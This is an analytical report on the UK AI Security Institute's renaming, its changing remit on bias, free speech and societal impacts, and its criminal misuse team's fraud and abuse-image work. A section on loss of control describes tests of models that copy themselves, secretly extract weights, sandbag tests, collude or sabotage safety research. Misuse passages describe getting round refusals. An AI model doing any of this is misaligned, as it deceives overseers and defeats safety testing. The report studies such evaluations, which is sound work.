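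The group still had some reason to worry. A government that leaves a danger out of its main public announcement may find it easier to drop the subject later, and a written answer takes a minister very little effort.

Others thought the name hardly mattered. MacKenzie's *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit* quoted Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, who said that the name might change but the work had to continue. Carson thought safety and security went together, since nobody is secure when AI is unsafe. The Center for AI Policy took a similar view, telling American policymakers that they could copy the new name provided the US institute kept working on both misuse and technical failures. Four months later the US institute dropped "safety" from its name, as Transformer had expected other institutes to do.

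### Comment in Parliament

Parliament paid little attention to the name in 2025. Members mostly asked whether the government would pass an AI law, and the institute tended to come up in the answers.

In a typical House of Lords exchange on 29 April (Parallel Parliament, 2025), Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, asked whether the government was "going backwards" after refusing to sign the Paris declaration, and read out the declaration's call for AI to be inclusive and ethical as well as safe. Lord Vallance, the science minister, said that it was "most certainly not going backwards" and cited the AI Security Institute, which was studying many models and publishing its approach. His answer addressed safety and openness but did little to address inclusion or ethics, because Kyle had ruled out bias as a focus for the institute two months earlier. When Baroness Kramer asked which words the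 government had wanted removed from the declaration, Vallance offered to write to her.

In July an MP asked how the institute's remit differed from the Alan Turing Institute's. The minister Feryal Clark replied that the AI Security Institute researches "the risks posed by advanced AI", their potential impacts and possible remedies, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute* (2025). That description alone could cover both biased advice and bioweapons. Later that month, Vallance told peers that it would be "very wrong" to rush a general AI Bill, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

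In the December debate, two of the 20 members who spoke directly criticised the new name. Shockat Adam, an independent, said the government had turned the institute away from wider concerns such as biased algorithms and people's rights, and that it would now work "solely" on security threats such as cyber-crime and biohacking. He said this risked a false sense of security, because a system protected from outside attackers could still have harms built into it. He wanted safety and security to count equally, and the institute to have a stronger remit in law.

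He was right that ministers had ruled out bias as a focus, but "solely" was an overstatement. Lloyd's October answer had listed loss of control among the institute's topics, and that is a danger built into the system in the sense Adam meant.

Victoria Collins, the Liberal Democrat spokesperson on science and technology, said safety and security were slightly different. She saw safety as "consumer facing", and argued that the renaming "undermines the importance of both". Her main example was people who become emotionally dependent on chatbots. The example was fair, because the institute had planned to study psychological effects when it began. But Collins did not claim the institute had stopped such work, and her demands concerned the government's online safety laws.

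Iqbal Mohamed, the independent MP who had called the debate, did not object to the name. He had prepared with help from the campaign group PauseAI, and defined AI safety as the possibility that AI could directly harm or kill people, through weapons, cyber-attacks, biological threats or escape from human control. This is close to what Kyle meant by security, except that Mohamed explicitly included loss of control. Mohamed praised the institute's "essential work" but complained that it depended on companies' goodwill. Ben Spencer, for the Conservatives, mentioned the new name without judging it.

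Narayan closed by saying he was delighted to hear the institute "praised across the House". He did not respond to Adam or Collins about the name.

In these exchanges, the critics of the name came from outside the two largest parties. Labour MPs such as Russell raised bias as a problem without blaming the institute for neglecting it. The complaint continued into March 2026, when the Liberal Democrat Earl Russell told the Lords that ministers had "conspicuously rebranded" the institute while shifting their language from safety to growth (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He took the name as evidence that the government's whole attitude to AI had changed, a much larger claim than the institute's own work could prove.

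### Predictions that later evidence can test

Most critics were in effect making predictions, which are easier to check than their views on which word best describes the institute's work.

| Prediction | Who raised the fear | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for bias end | Birtwistle, Adam | No new tests of how models treat different groups | New published tests of this kind |
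| Wider social research ends | Birtwistle | No new studies of persuasion, emotional dependence or unequal outcomes | New studies, with staff and money behind them |
| Loss-of-control research shrinks | Center for AI Policy | Fewer staff, less money or fewer studies on deception and resistance to correction | Steady or growing work on these subjects |
| Testing becomes lenient to companies | Khlaaf | The institute softens or withholds bad results about partners' models | It publishes serious weaknesses in partners' models |

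Bias and wider social research need separate rows in the table because the institute could drop one and expand the other. Kyle ruled out a focus on bias and freedom of speech, but not research on how chatbots persuade people or how people come to depend on them. The institute has since published research on how AI agents are used, drawing on 177,000 tools, so it has not confined itself to weapons and crime.

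Bias was already missing from the technical results of May 2024, so even if Birtwistle's fear comes true, the renaming may not be the reason.

Research on loss of control could grow and still become a smaller share of the institute's work, for instance if the new criminal misuse team took most of the extra staff. Growth would favour Transformer's forecast over the Center for AI Policy's. It would not show that the word "security" had protected the research, because any government would have had reason to spend more on it as models became more capable.

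Leniency is the hardest of the four to detect. If an Anthropic model does well in the institute's tests, the testers may have been lenient or the model may be safe. Comparing the institute's results with those of outside testers on the same model would help show which is true, but nobody outside government can do this for results that stay secret.

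## How the remit changed on paper, and where bias and free speech went

No law sets out what the institute must study. Its remit is whatever ministers and officials have written down in a founding paper, progress reports, web pages, a research agenda and job adverts. These documents are good evidence of what the institute planned and how it wanted outsiders to see it, but they can mislead about what staff did. In February 2024, for example, the AI Safety Institute defined its work on societal impacts without mentioning bias, but described two studies of bias in the same paper.

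### The founding paper and the research agenda

*Our Research Agenda* gives the fullest account of the AI Security Institute's remit under its new name. The institute had published it by 6 May 2025, when techUK (2025), a trade association for technology companies, summarised it. The agenda lists six areas of risk: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. Most of the subjects in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's founding paper survived in some form.

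| Subject | Founding paper, November 2023 | Research agenda, spring 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | "Minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" | "Equip governments with a scientific understanding" of AI risks |
| Bias | "Biased outputs and reasoning" and "systemic discrimination" | Not among the six areas of risk |
| Democracy and disinformation | "Impacts on democracy" and "large-scale disinformation campaigns" | "Mass dissemination of AI-generated content" |
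| Persuasion | "Manipulation and persuasion" | AI that can "manipulate, persuade, deceive, or imperceptibly influence" people |
| Psychological harm | "Psychological impacts" | One-sided emotional bonds with chatbots, and harm from AI advice |
| Loss of control | Deceiving operators, self-replicating, adapting to intervention | Harmful action "without meaningful human oversight" |

Bias is the only subject in the table with no replacement. In its 2023 launch announcement, the UK government had used the ability to analyse training data for bias as its example of the technical tools the institute would provide.

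The institute did not say in the agenda why it had dropped bias, but it did explain how it chooses subjects. It looks for risks that could cause "severe and widespread harm" or threaten national security, that the most advanced AI makes worse, and that a government body is well placed to reduce. Skewed career advice would fit these criteria poorly. It could reach millions of people, but the harm to any one teenager is hard to call severe, and weaker models give skewed advice too.

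But these criteria can't be the whole explanation. The institute kept changes in the labour market on its list, which are no more a security threat than bias is. It also acknowledged that it had adjusted the programme over time in response to "government and international priorities", and Kyle had made the government's priority clear in February.

The new mission matters less than it may seem, because informing governments was one of the institute's jobs from the start. In the agenda, the institute wrote that it "was set up to" give governments a scientific understanding of AI risks, although its stated mission had been to minimise surprise. A surviving copy of the AI Safety Institute's *About us* page still has the older wording. The new sentence makes an existing task the stated mission, and the main thing it drops is the word "humanity".

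### What became of "societal impacts"

*Third progress report* (Hogarth, 2024) divided the old societal strand into how AI affects its users and what they use it for. The 2025 agenda includes both under new headings. "Human influence" covers how chatbots affect the people who talk to them. "Societal resilience" covers how businesses, organisations and individuals are using AI, and what could go wrong on a large scale as a result.

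The institute called societal resilience "a new research activity for 2025", which is partly true. The detail in its list of large-scale risks was new. The list included overreliance on AI, unstable markets when many AI agents interact, and failures in critical infrastructure. But since February 2024, the institute had been planning to find out what people use AI for.

The institute still planned to study career advice. Under "human influence", it would test whether people who ask AI models for advice on health, relationships or careers end up better or worse off. In the 2024 test, staff had instead checked whether the advice changed with the teenager's sex or the parents' occupations. The newer kind of study could show that the advice helps the average user but miss that it serves poorer users badly. Researchers could add that comparison with little extra work by recording participants'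 backgrounds, but the institute did not list it as an aim.

Two other plans are close to the subject of bias but do not cover it. In the agenda, the institute hoped to learn whether some groups are easier for an AI system to deceive. In a separate account of its societal resilience work, it said it would study which groups are most at risk from AI and monitor AI's use in education, healthcare and justice. Both plans concern how vulnerable people are, while a test for bias would measure how the model treats them. A model can treat two groups unequally even when both are equally hard to deceive.

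### Rachovitsa's charge of erasure

Mando Rachovitsa, a human rights lawyer at the University of Nottingham, made the most specific claim about the institute's wording in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, an essay published on the international law site Opinio Juris in November 2025. She wrote that the institute had distanced its public materials from the phrases "societal impacts", "unequal outcomes", "harming individual welfare" and "public accountability". She said "societal resilience" had replaced "societal impacts", and language about keeping the public safe and secure had replaced "public accountability". She concluded that Britain and the United States were erasing the vocabulary and expertise of AI safety.

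Rachovitsa did not reproduce the earlier pages, but other documents from before and after the change support part of her claim.

She was right about "societal resilience", which Politico had also noticed in February 2025. On a version of its research page from around the time of the renaming, the AI Security Institute already described its work as "societal resilience research". But two of the institute's job adverts from after the renaming used the older label, offering posts in the "Societal Impacts team". The *Research Engineer* advert had a deadline of 21 June 2026, and the *Strategy & Delivery Adviser* advert is undated but uses the institute's new name. Either the team kept its name while the website changed, or the institute brought the name back.

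"Unequal outcomes" disappeared from the institute's examples of societal impacts, though perhaps before the renaming. A job advert that closed on 28 August 2024 gave four examples: damage to trust in information, to psychological wellbeing and to cognitive wellbeing, and unequal outcomes. The job site universitypositions.eu carried the same list. In October 2024, the institute gave different examples of its work on societal impacts: whether AI can manipulate people's beliefs and whether its advice is "safe and beneficial".

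Another recruitment advert for the societal impacts team, published when the institute was still called the AI Safety Institute, listed the team's core topics as help with criminal activities, damage to trust in information, harm to psychological wellbeing, and malicious social engineering (manipulating people into giving away secrets or access). It did not list unequal outcomes. The June 2026 advert gave the same four topics in almost the same words.

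The older advert uses the institute's old name, which suggests it dates from before February 2025. If it does, the team's description of its subject hardly changed with the renaming, and crime was already listed first. This is some of the best written evidence for Kyle's claim of continuity, but it isn't conclusive, because the advert is undated and job sites often keep old text in circulation. The lists also gave examples or core topics and may not have been complete.

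The loss of the phrase "harming individual welfare" is weak evidence that the remit changed, because the institute named psychological wellbeing as a concern both before the renaming, in August 2024, and after it, in June 2026.

In 2023, the department wrote that governments should provide "publicly accountable evaluations" of AI systems. On its *About* page, the AI Security Institute instead says that governments have a key role "in AI's rapid progress" and that its work informs them "so they can keep the public safe". Public accountability gives people a reason to expect to see the evaluation results, whereas a government can keep people safe without telling them anything.

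The change fits Kyle's remark in Munich that the government would share test results with allies but could not discuss them publicly. But it was a change of degree, because the institute had never planned to publish everything, and in 2024 it already kept its methods confidential so that developers could not prepare for the tests.

Rachovitsa overreached in her broader conclusions. She wrote that the institute now focuses only on security risks, and that its agenda seems to leave little room for research on societal resilience and human influence. Both are among the agenda's six areas, and the institute set out methods and future projects for each. In May 2026 it announced a partnership with Microsoft that included research on societal resilience. Meyer made a similar mistake on the day of the renaming, reporting that the institute was "no longer keeping an eye on societal risks".

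The institute left many of its 2024 posts online, with a note at the top about the new name, so "erasing" is also too strong a word for what happened to the older documents. One of them, *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety*, still describes an institute that works on "a wide spectrum of AI risks" and offers grants for research on the broader risks to society.

A more careful version of Rachovitsa's complaint would be about emphasis. "Impacts" draws attention to what an AI system does to people, and so to the company that built it, whereas "resilience" draws attention to how well people and institutions cope. If a chatbot misleads patients, an official thinking about impacts might ask the developer to fix it, while one thinking about resilience might train doctors to spot the errors. The institute still takes the first approach when it reports weaknesses to developers, but the word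 "resilience" places slightly less responsibility on companies.

In the foreword to the founding paper, the technology secretary Michelle Donelan wrote that Britain was shaping AI's development, rather than waiting to react to it, "to ensure public safety and human flourishing". The industry trade association techUK summarised the renamed institute's role in nearly the same terms, but gave the purpose as "ensuring national security". The institute uses broader language about itself, and on its home page it still speaks of making advanced AI "safe, secure and beneficial".

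### Loss of control

The written remit on loss of control grew from one paragraph in the department's 2023 list of test areas to more space than any other risk in the institute's 2025 agenda. Staff had built 50 tasks to test whether a model could copy itself across the internet, including one in which the model must secretly extract another model's weights (the numbers that make it work) while doing a legitimate job. They also planned to study "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test to hide what it can do.

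The new name did affect the institute's definition, which put "the misuse of AI systems escalating out of control" first, ahead of systems that take harmful action without human oversight. But most of the planned research concerns models that hide their abilities, collude with other models or sabotage safety research, all of which can happen without a criminal being involved.

The institute's research agenda left out its work on dual-use science altogether, although chemical and biological weapons had been a priority since 2023, and the institute warned that it could not publish the full scope of its research. The length of a section in the agenda therefore doesn't measure the effort spent on that subject. Sensitivity is a plausible reason for omitting the weapons work, but a poor one for omitting bias, which the institute had written about openly.

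### Free speech

Kyle ruled out both bias and freedom of speech. The institute had studied bias, but it had never listed freedom of speech among its subjects, either in the four test areas of the founding paper or in the four strands that Hogarth described three months later.

The institute had worked on related subjects, including disinformation. Before the Bletchley summit, researchers asked a language model to invent a user for a simulated social network, as someone spreading disinformation might do. The institute reported that the false identity was highly convincing and that someone could produce thousands more with little time or effort. It did not report testing whether the invented user could change anyone's mind.

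In the founding paper, officials had also suggested research on reducing the "filter bubble effects" of personalised assistants, which may mostly show people views they already hold. The institute later moved towards measuring persuasion directly. In the undated advert under the old name, one example of the team's research questions was whether AI can "effectively change people's political and social views". According to Meyer, the institute also invited grant applications on AI's potential to manipulate public opinion. Elections as such were not among its test areas in 2023 or its six areas of risk in 2025, although studies of political persuasion are relevant to them.

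None of this involved deciding what people may say. Kyle may have wanted to reassure those opponents of government research on disinformation who see it as a first step towards censorship, but the research continued. In its 2025 agenda, the institute planned to study how AI could subtly steer people for commercial or political ends. In the June 2026 advert, it was still recruiting people to study damage to trust in information, and its home page features its experiments on persuasion.

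When Kyle made his announcement, his department was already in charge of policy on online speech. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act 2023, which requires social media platforms and search engines to deal with illegal content and protect children while taking account of users' freedom of expression. Ofcom regulates the services that people use, and its duties under the Act do not amount to a programme for testing whether a new language model leans towards one party or refuses to discuss certain opinions. The institute had not run such a programme either, so it had no free speech work to hand over.

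### The Fairness Innovation Challenge

There was work on bias to hand over, and Kyle had told Onwurah that his department was dealing with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and AI assurance.

The challenge was a competition for grants. According to Innovate UK's *Fairness Innovation Challenge* page, applications opened on 16 October 2023 and closed on 13 December, with the winners due in spring 2024. The challenge therefore began ten days before Sunak announced the institute, and under a different government from the one that renamed it. Nobody designed it to take over the institute's work on bias, because neither the institute nor that work existed yet.

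The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a unit within the department, helped to run the challenge. A few weeks later, the department wrote in the founding paper that the institute's tests of societal impacts would build on the work of several organisations, including the centre. So in 2023 officials expected the two bodies to complement each other. In 2025 Kyle cited the centre's challenge as a reason for the institute not to work on the subject.

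UKAuthority's *DSIT opens AI Fairness Innovation Challenge* reported that the competition had only £400,000 in total, with at most £130,000 for each project. The institute says its own funding is £66 million a year, so it receives £400,000 in a little over two days.

The money went to four projects, according to the UK government's account of the findings. The Open University looked for ways to make AI systems in higher education fairer. The Alan Turing Institute made a toolkit for small financial firms and developers to check language models for fairness. King's College London worked on bias in systems that warn hospital staff when a patient may be about to have a cardiac arrest. The company Coefficient Systems studied bias in software that screens CVs.

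Applicants had to take a "socio-technical" approach and not just change the code, because purely technical fixes risk breaking British equality law (fundsforNGOs, 2025). If a CV screener gives women lower scores than equally qualified men, for example, a programmer could even out the results by setting a lower pass mark for women. But the employer would then be treating individual men worse because of their sex, which can also be unlawful. A better remedy might be to find out which part of the CV misleads the software, such as a career break, and change how the employer uses it.

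The four projects were sensible and addressed part of Birtwistle's complaint about bias in applications, but none was a programme to test the newest models from the leading developers. The Turing toolkit came closest, but it was for companies to use on their own systems.

The challenge has also ended. The government published its findings in *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* towards the end of 2025, about ten months after Kyle's letter. Kyle had described the challenge as a place where his department was currently dealing with bias, but the department had chosen a fixed number of projects, and a competition like that does not go on to examine later models.

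### AI assurance

Kyle's other example is harder to identify because he named no programme, budget or date. Before buying an AI tool that assesses loan applications, for instance, a bank might hire an outside firm to inspect the developer's records, run matched applications through the tool and report any difference between groups. The government's role is mainly to encourage the market for such checks with guidance and examples of good practice.

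Assurance is well suited to checking for bias. Its advantage over central testing is that an assessor can examine the tool in the setting where the bank will use it, with the bank's own customers and rules. But the check happens only if someone wants it and pays for it.

In the institute's 2023 founding paper, officials cited the department's collection of assurance techniques as a sign of private activity, but said that only a few private organisations were evaluating the most advanced systems. Most of those evaluations took place inside the companies that built the models, and nobody outside could verify the results. The department used this as one of its arguments for creating the institute. Kyle was therefore relying, for bias, on the kind of arrangement his department had found inadequate in 2023, and he did not say what had improved since.

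### Equality law

The Equality Act 2010 applies to discrimination by AI, and employers can't avoid liability by blaming the software. The Act forbids employers, landlords, public bodies and businesses that serve the public from treating people worse because of any of nine characteristics, including sex, race, age and disability. It also covers indirect discrimination, where an organisation applies the same rule to everyone, the rule puts one group at a disadvantage, and the organisation can't justify it.

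The Equality and Human Rights Commission enforces the Equality Act. The data protection regulator can intervene when an organisation uses personal data unfairly, and the Financial Conduct Authority supervises lenders and insurers. All three can deal with a biased system once an organisation is using it, and have legal powers that the institute never had. A regulator or tribunal can help someone who has lost a job or a loan far more than a research paper can.

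The most striking example of bias that the institute found was a model recommending different careers to richer and poorer teenagers. Social class is not one of the nine characteristics protected by the Equality Act, so a careers service that gave such advice would not break the Act merely by treating poorer teenagers differently. It might do so if the pattern also put, say, one ethnic group at a disadvantage. Parliament might still want research that measures such inequalities before deciding whether to change the law.

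### Whether anyone tests frontier models for bias

No British public body appears to have the job of testing frontier models for bias. The institute has the staff and early access to the models, but ministers have told it to focus elsewhere. The regulators deal mainly with organisations that use AI, the fairness projects have finished, and assurance depends on private demand.

One can reasonably argue that the state need not do this work. The department said in the founding paper that the institute should concentrate on research that others can't or won't do, and that only governments can run some national security tests because these require very sensitive knowledge. Testing a chatbot for bias requires no such knowledge, so a university team can test a released model and publish the results. The institute's own image study began as a repeat of outside research.

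But academics usually have to wait until the public can use a model. By then companies may have built products on it, and the developer has less reason to delay or retrain it. Before release, it is mainly the developer's staff and anyone they invite who can test a model for bias. When the government launched the institute, it promised that AI companies would no longer be "marking their own homework" on safety. Companies still largely check their own models for bias, unless the institute runs tests it has not made public.

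## The criminal misuse team and its record

The criminal misuse team was the only new unit Kyle announced with the new name, so its record is a good way to check what the change produced. The institute's publications can't show what the team did privately for police forces and AI companies.

### The brief

In its February 2025 press release, the UK government said the team would research "a range of crime and security issues" jointly with the Home Office. The only specific task it described was exploring ways to stop abusers from using AI to make sexual images of children. It also listed fraud among the crimes that AI could enable.

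By May the AI Security Institute had a research agenda, in which it wrote that nobody yet knew which kinds of crime AI was most likely to expand. It planned to measure how much frontier models help criminals beyond what they can already find on the internet or the dark web. Ministers had used child sexual abuse material as their main example in the announcement three months earlier, but the institute still described it as "one emerging area we are exploring".

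The institute's societal impacts team had already covered crime, but the subject now had its own team and a formal partner.

### The figures on abuse images and fraud

Kyle said in Munich that the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) had seen reports of AI-generated abuse material quadruple in a year. He was probably rounding down, since the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) gives a 380% rise in reports requiring action in 2024, a nearly fivefold increase.

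The charity's later figures count images and videos instead of reports, and one report can cover many images. The IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) says analysts found 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025, 14% more than the year before. The charity's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026) says the number of AI videos they found rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,440 in 2025. Together, these figures imply that the number of still images fell from roughly 7,000 to roughly 4,600.

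The number of still images then increased again. In October 2026 the IWF (2026) announced that it had found more in the first half of the year than in all of 2025. In *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, Pandey (2026) reported 6,310 for the first half of 2026 and 4,512 for 2025.

These are counts of what analysts found, which depends on where they looked. The IWF found 3,512 AI images on a single dark-web forum in one month, a figure the institute quotes in *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* (2025), so one productive search can change an annual total substantially. AI material is also still a comparatively small part of all the abuse material the charity deals with, as its chief executive acknowledges in the foreword to the IWF's 2026 report on AI. But better searching can't easily explain a rise from 13 videos to more than 3,000, and Kyle was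 right that the problem was growing fast.

The evidence on fraud is much weaker. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026), the institute's main study of the subject, cites British figures for three types of fraud. Romance fraud costs victims £106 million a year, identity fraud makes up 59% of reported fraud cases, and the average loss when a fraudster impersonates a chief executive is more than £10,000. All three figures cover fraud with or without AI. Nobody has a reliable figure for AI's share, partly because fraudsters hide what they do and incident reports rarely name the model.

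### How the research works

Researchers first break a crime into stages, with help from police and Home Office experts, and ask where AI could make a difference. For example, a fraudster who poses as a chief executive has to choose a company, learn how it makes payments, write a convincing message and avoid detection. AI might help a lot with writing the message but hardly at all with the other stages.

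Testers then measure the model's uplift, or how much more it helps a criminal than existing tools do. If a model produces a letter that anyone could have copied from a website, the uplift is close to zero, however alarming the letter looks. Testers also check whether the model refuses criminal requests, including when the person asking hides the purpose. A model that refuses every such request might still be very useful to a criminal who found a way round its safeguards.

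The institute passes the results to developers, so they can train models to refuse more reliably, and to government partners, who can use them to decide where police should focus.

The institute described an early test of this kind in its agenda. Staff and government partners wrote questions asking for technical help with crimes such as embezzlement. Some were openly harmful and others could have had an innocent purpose. Staff reworded the questions to make a larger set, gave them to several models, and had another model grade each answer as substantial, unsubstantial or a refusal. The institute gave no results, but it acknowledged that the test covered only text and single questions, and measured only whether a model complied. A model could therefore have done badly by readily giving advice that was useless to a criminal.

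In July 2025 the institute set out a wider programme in *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* It was most concerned about realistic fake audio and video, models that can plan and search the web, and AI agents that could commit crimes on a large scale with little human effort. It planned to test consumer apps built on AI models as well as the models themselves. It had also built software to look for signs of misuse in anonymised records of how people use AI.

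### Why abuse images are a special case

Testers usually check a safeguard by trying to make it fail. Testing an image model's safeguards against child sexual abuse images this way risks creating one, and British law forbids making or possessing such images however they are produced. In December 2025, AISI wrote that this applied "in all contexts". Developers and child protection groups therefore could not test models for this directly, and most companies relied on indirect and imperfect methods.

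Another gap in the law was that it banned the images but not possession of a model built to make them. According to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, offenders take an ordinary image model, train it further on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, and sometimes sell the result.

In early February 2025, about two weeks before the renaming, the government announced its plan to close that gap, so the new team can't be credited with it. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence in England and Wales to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply something made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The factsheet says the offence will also apply in Scotland and Northern Ireland, and will not criminalise the developers of general models that offenders misuse.

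People have a defence if they received the tool without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time, or if they had no reason to suspect what it was. The intelligence agencies and Ofcom have named defences. The institute has no defence of its own, though a general one covers anyone acting to prevent, detect or investigate crime.

In November 2025 the government announced a solution for testers in *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*. The technology and home secretaries would be able to designate AI developers and charities such as the IWF as authorised testers. The institute says it helped shape the law. It also agreed to work with the Home Office on the conditions for testing, which must prevent images from leaking and protect the wellbeing of the people who see them.

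The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law on 29 April 2026, but much of it did not take effect at once. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* briefing (2026), from the law firm, reported that only certain provisions came into force on 29 June. In late August, the official text of the Act still marked the offence of possessing an image-making tool as not in force, 18 months after ministers had announced it. The testing provision needs a further step because the Act only gives ministers a power to permit testing.

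### Guidance with Thorn

The institute's main product on abuse images is a safety protocol that it wrote with Thorn, an organisation that builds technology to protect children. They published it on 17 December 2025. Thorn (2025) called it a "roadmap" for developers and for the platforms that host models, covering every stage from training to moderation.

Developers can use the protocol to make a model harder to prompt or adapt for abuse, and hosting platforms can use its advice on monitoring, controlling access and responding to misuse. The institute and Thorn also listed unsolved problems, such as reliably detecting abuse images in enormous sets of training images.

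The protocol is voluntary. In January 2026 an MP asked about making it compulsory for all AI developers. In an answer on Parallel Parliament, Narayan said that "no option is off the table" but made no commitment. He added that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others had signed up to the principles of earlier versions of the guidance. That makes large companies more likely to follow the new guidance, but it also means that the institute and Thorn were extending existing work and that the companies most willing to cooperate had already done so.

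Voluntary guidance is least likely to reach the people who cause most of the harm. An offender who has downloaded an open model can retrain it at home, where no developer or platform can see it. The institute accepts that testing models before release can't prevent this. It is mapping how offenders make and exchange the images to find other points where companies or the police could intervene.

### The fraud study

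Mai and colleagues published the institute's fraud study in February 2026. They do not mention the criminal misuse team, but the study is probably that team's work, because the design closely follows the criminal misuse section of the 2025 agenda. However, the institute lists it under "Societal Resilience" on its website, and one of the eight authors is Chris Summerfield, whom the institute chose in 2024 to lead its work on societal impacts. The new team and the old societal strand seem to have been closer than the announcement suggested.

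The researchers studied romance scams, impersonation of chief executives and identity theft. They wrote a version of each for an unskilled individual, a technically skilled individual and an organised group, and divided each crime into six stages, from planning to reaching more victims. At each stage they asked the model for the same information twice, once in an openly criminal question and once in a question that included an innocent reason. Police and policy experts checked that the scenarios were realistic.

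They put the questions to 14 models in 20,088 combinations and ran each combination five times. An AI grader gave every answer two scores from one to six. "Actionability" measured whether a criminal could use the answer as it stood, and "information access" measured whether it went beyond what experts thought a web search would provide.

| Score | Actionability, all models | Information access, all models | Actionability, two "uncensored" models | Information access, two "uncensored" models |
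|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2: refusal, or nothing beyond generic advice or a basic search | 88.5% | 67.5% | Not given | Not given |
| 3: a draft that needs work, or information organised better than by hand | 5.9% | 25.0% | Not given | Not given |
| 4–6: ready to use, or detailed specialist guidance | 5.6% | 7.5% | 22.5% | 10.7% |

"Uncensored" models, which are open models retrained to remove their safeguards, gave ready-to-use help four times as often as the average. The choice of model affected actionability more than anything else did, while the skill of the imagined criminal had little effect. Questions that included an innocent reason got more help than openly criminal ones, by an average of 0.86 points for actionability and 1.20 for information.

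Mai and colleagues concluded that text models give fairly little help to fraudsters who don't work hard to get round the safeguards. The actionability scores support this, but the information scores are less reassuring, because almost a third of the answers went beyond what the experts thought a web search would provide.

The institute's summary, *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, is more reassuring than the paper. It states that the most harmful answers came "almost entirely" from open models with weakened or missing safeguards. The paper's figures do not support this. The two uncensored models gave ready-to-use answers at a higher rate, but they supplied only about one in 15 of all the answers, so they account for roughly a quarter of the ready-to-use ones. Most of the rest must have come from ordinary models, because the researchers tested many more of them.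 The highest predicted score for information also belonged to an ordinary commercial model.

The summary also reported no trend towards more help from models with extended reasoning, which work through a problem at length before they answer. These models did not score higher than others overall, but Mai and colleagues found that, among them, longer reasoning went with more helpful answers. A developer who read only the summary could conclude that ordinary models needed little further work, when the paper calls for safeguards that can recognise a harmful purpose over a whole conversation.

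The study has other limits, most of which the researchers list themselves. They did not compare the models with people using a search engine, so their measure of uplift depends on expert judgement. They tried only simple ways of getting round the safeguards. The AI grader agreed with human experts on actionability less closely than the experts agreed with one another (0.72 against 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement). They also tested only text, although much of the reported fraud involving AI relies on fake images and video. The study would not have covered the deepfake theft that Kyle described in Munich.

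The results are also becoming dated. All 14 models date from 2025 or earlier, and by September 2026 the institute was testing GPT-6 Astra for other risks. The method can be reused on newer models, so it may prove more valuable than the percentages. Only verified researchers can get the questions and detailed grading rules, which is a sensible precaution but makes the work harder for others to check.

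### What the institute has not published

AISI has published little about its work on criminal misuse. Of the roughly 70 posts it put on its blog between the renaming and late November 2026, three were directly about crime: the July 2025 plan, the December 2025 post on abuse images and the summary of the fraud study. Two others touch on the subject. One covers an international exercise in July 2025 that tested AI agents on fraud, among other things, and the other announced a partnership in February 2026 with the voice company ElevenLabs on the security and social effects of AI voices.

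| What the institute planned | When it said so | What its blog showed by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-step tests of help with crime | May 2025 | The fraud study |
| Comparison with people using internet search | May 2025 | No results |
| Tests of images, audio and video | May 2025 | The ElevenLabs partnership, but no results on crime |
| Tests of consumer apps | July 2025 | No results |
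| Analysis of criminals' use of AI | May 2025 | No results |
| Guidance on preventing abuse images | December 2025 | The protocol with Thorn |
| Possible funding for outside research on abuse images | December 2025 | No dedicated awards |

The institute may have done work even where a row is empty. It wrote in its agenda that it tests models for criminal misuse before and after release and gives the findings to developers. Neither a company nor the police would want the company's weaknesses published before it had fixed them. Legal limits also explain why there are no direct tests of abuse images.

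Secrecy is a weaker explanation for some of the other gaps. The institute could compare AI users with people using a search engine and publish the overall result without the questions, as it did with the fraud study. It has also published detailed results on cyber-attacks, which are at least as sensitive. It is more likely that a small team has finished only part of its programme, but the institute has not published the staff numbers needed to settle this.

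In July 2025, five months after Kyle announced the criminal misuse team, the institute advertised for someone to lead its work, a research scientist and a research engineer. UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025) described the hiring as an expansion. If the team had no permanent leader that summer, it had little more than six months to produce the work that appeared by February 2026. But an existing leader may have been leaving, or someone may have been running the team temporarily.

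The institute announced 20 grants in April 2025 for making society more resilient to AI, and 60 in February 2026 for alignment research. Neither round was specifically for research on crime, though some of the first 20 grants may be relevant to fraud. In December 2025 the institute said only that it was "exploring" what outside research on abuse images it could support.

### Whether the work belongs in the Home Office

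The Home Office, which is responsible for policing, had its own research on criminal use of AI. *Keeping police one step ahead of criminals using AI*, a case study, describes reports the department commissioned on how criminals could use AI products in four areas. It names fraud and child abuse images among the crimes AI is already accelerating. A second team in another department risks repeating this work.

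Researchers at Lancaster University and the Alan Turing Institute proposed giving much of this work to a new AI Crime Taskforce inside the National Crime Agency, which investigates serious and organised crime, according to Lancaster University's *UK law enforcement inadequately equipped to tackle AI-enabled crime*. The Home Office would fund it. The taskforce would gather data from police forces on the tools criminals use and identify what still limits criminals' use of AI, according to UKAuthority's *Alan Turing Institute calls for AI crime taskforce*. The second task closely resembles the AI Security Institute's plan to find the stages of a crime at which AI would help most.

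The Home Office, however, would struggle to test the models. The institute has specialists who know how to get round safeguards, and companies already give it early access to new systems. If a forthcoming model could hold a convincing phone call in a stranger's voice, the institute might warn its developer before release, while the police would probably learn of it from victims. Police data can't replace such a warning because it describes crimes that have already happened.

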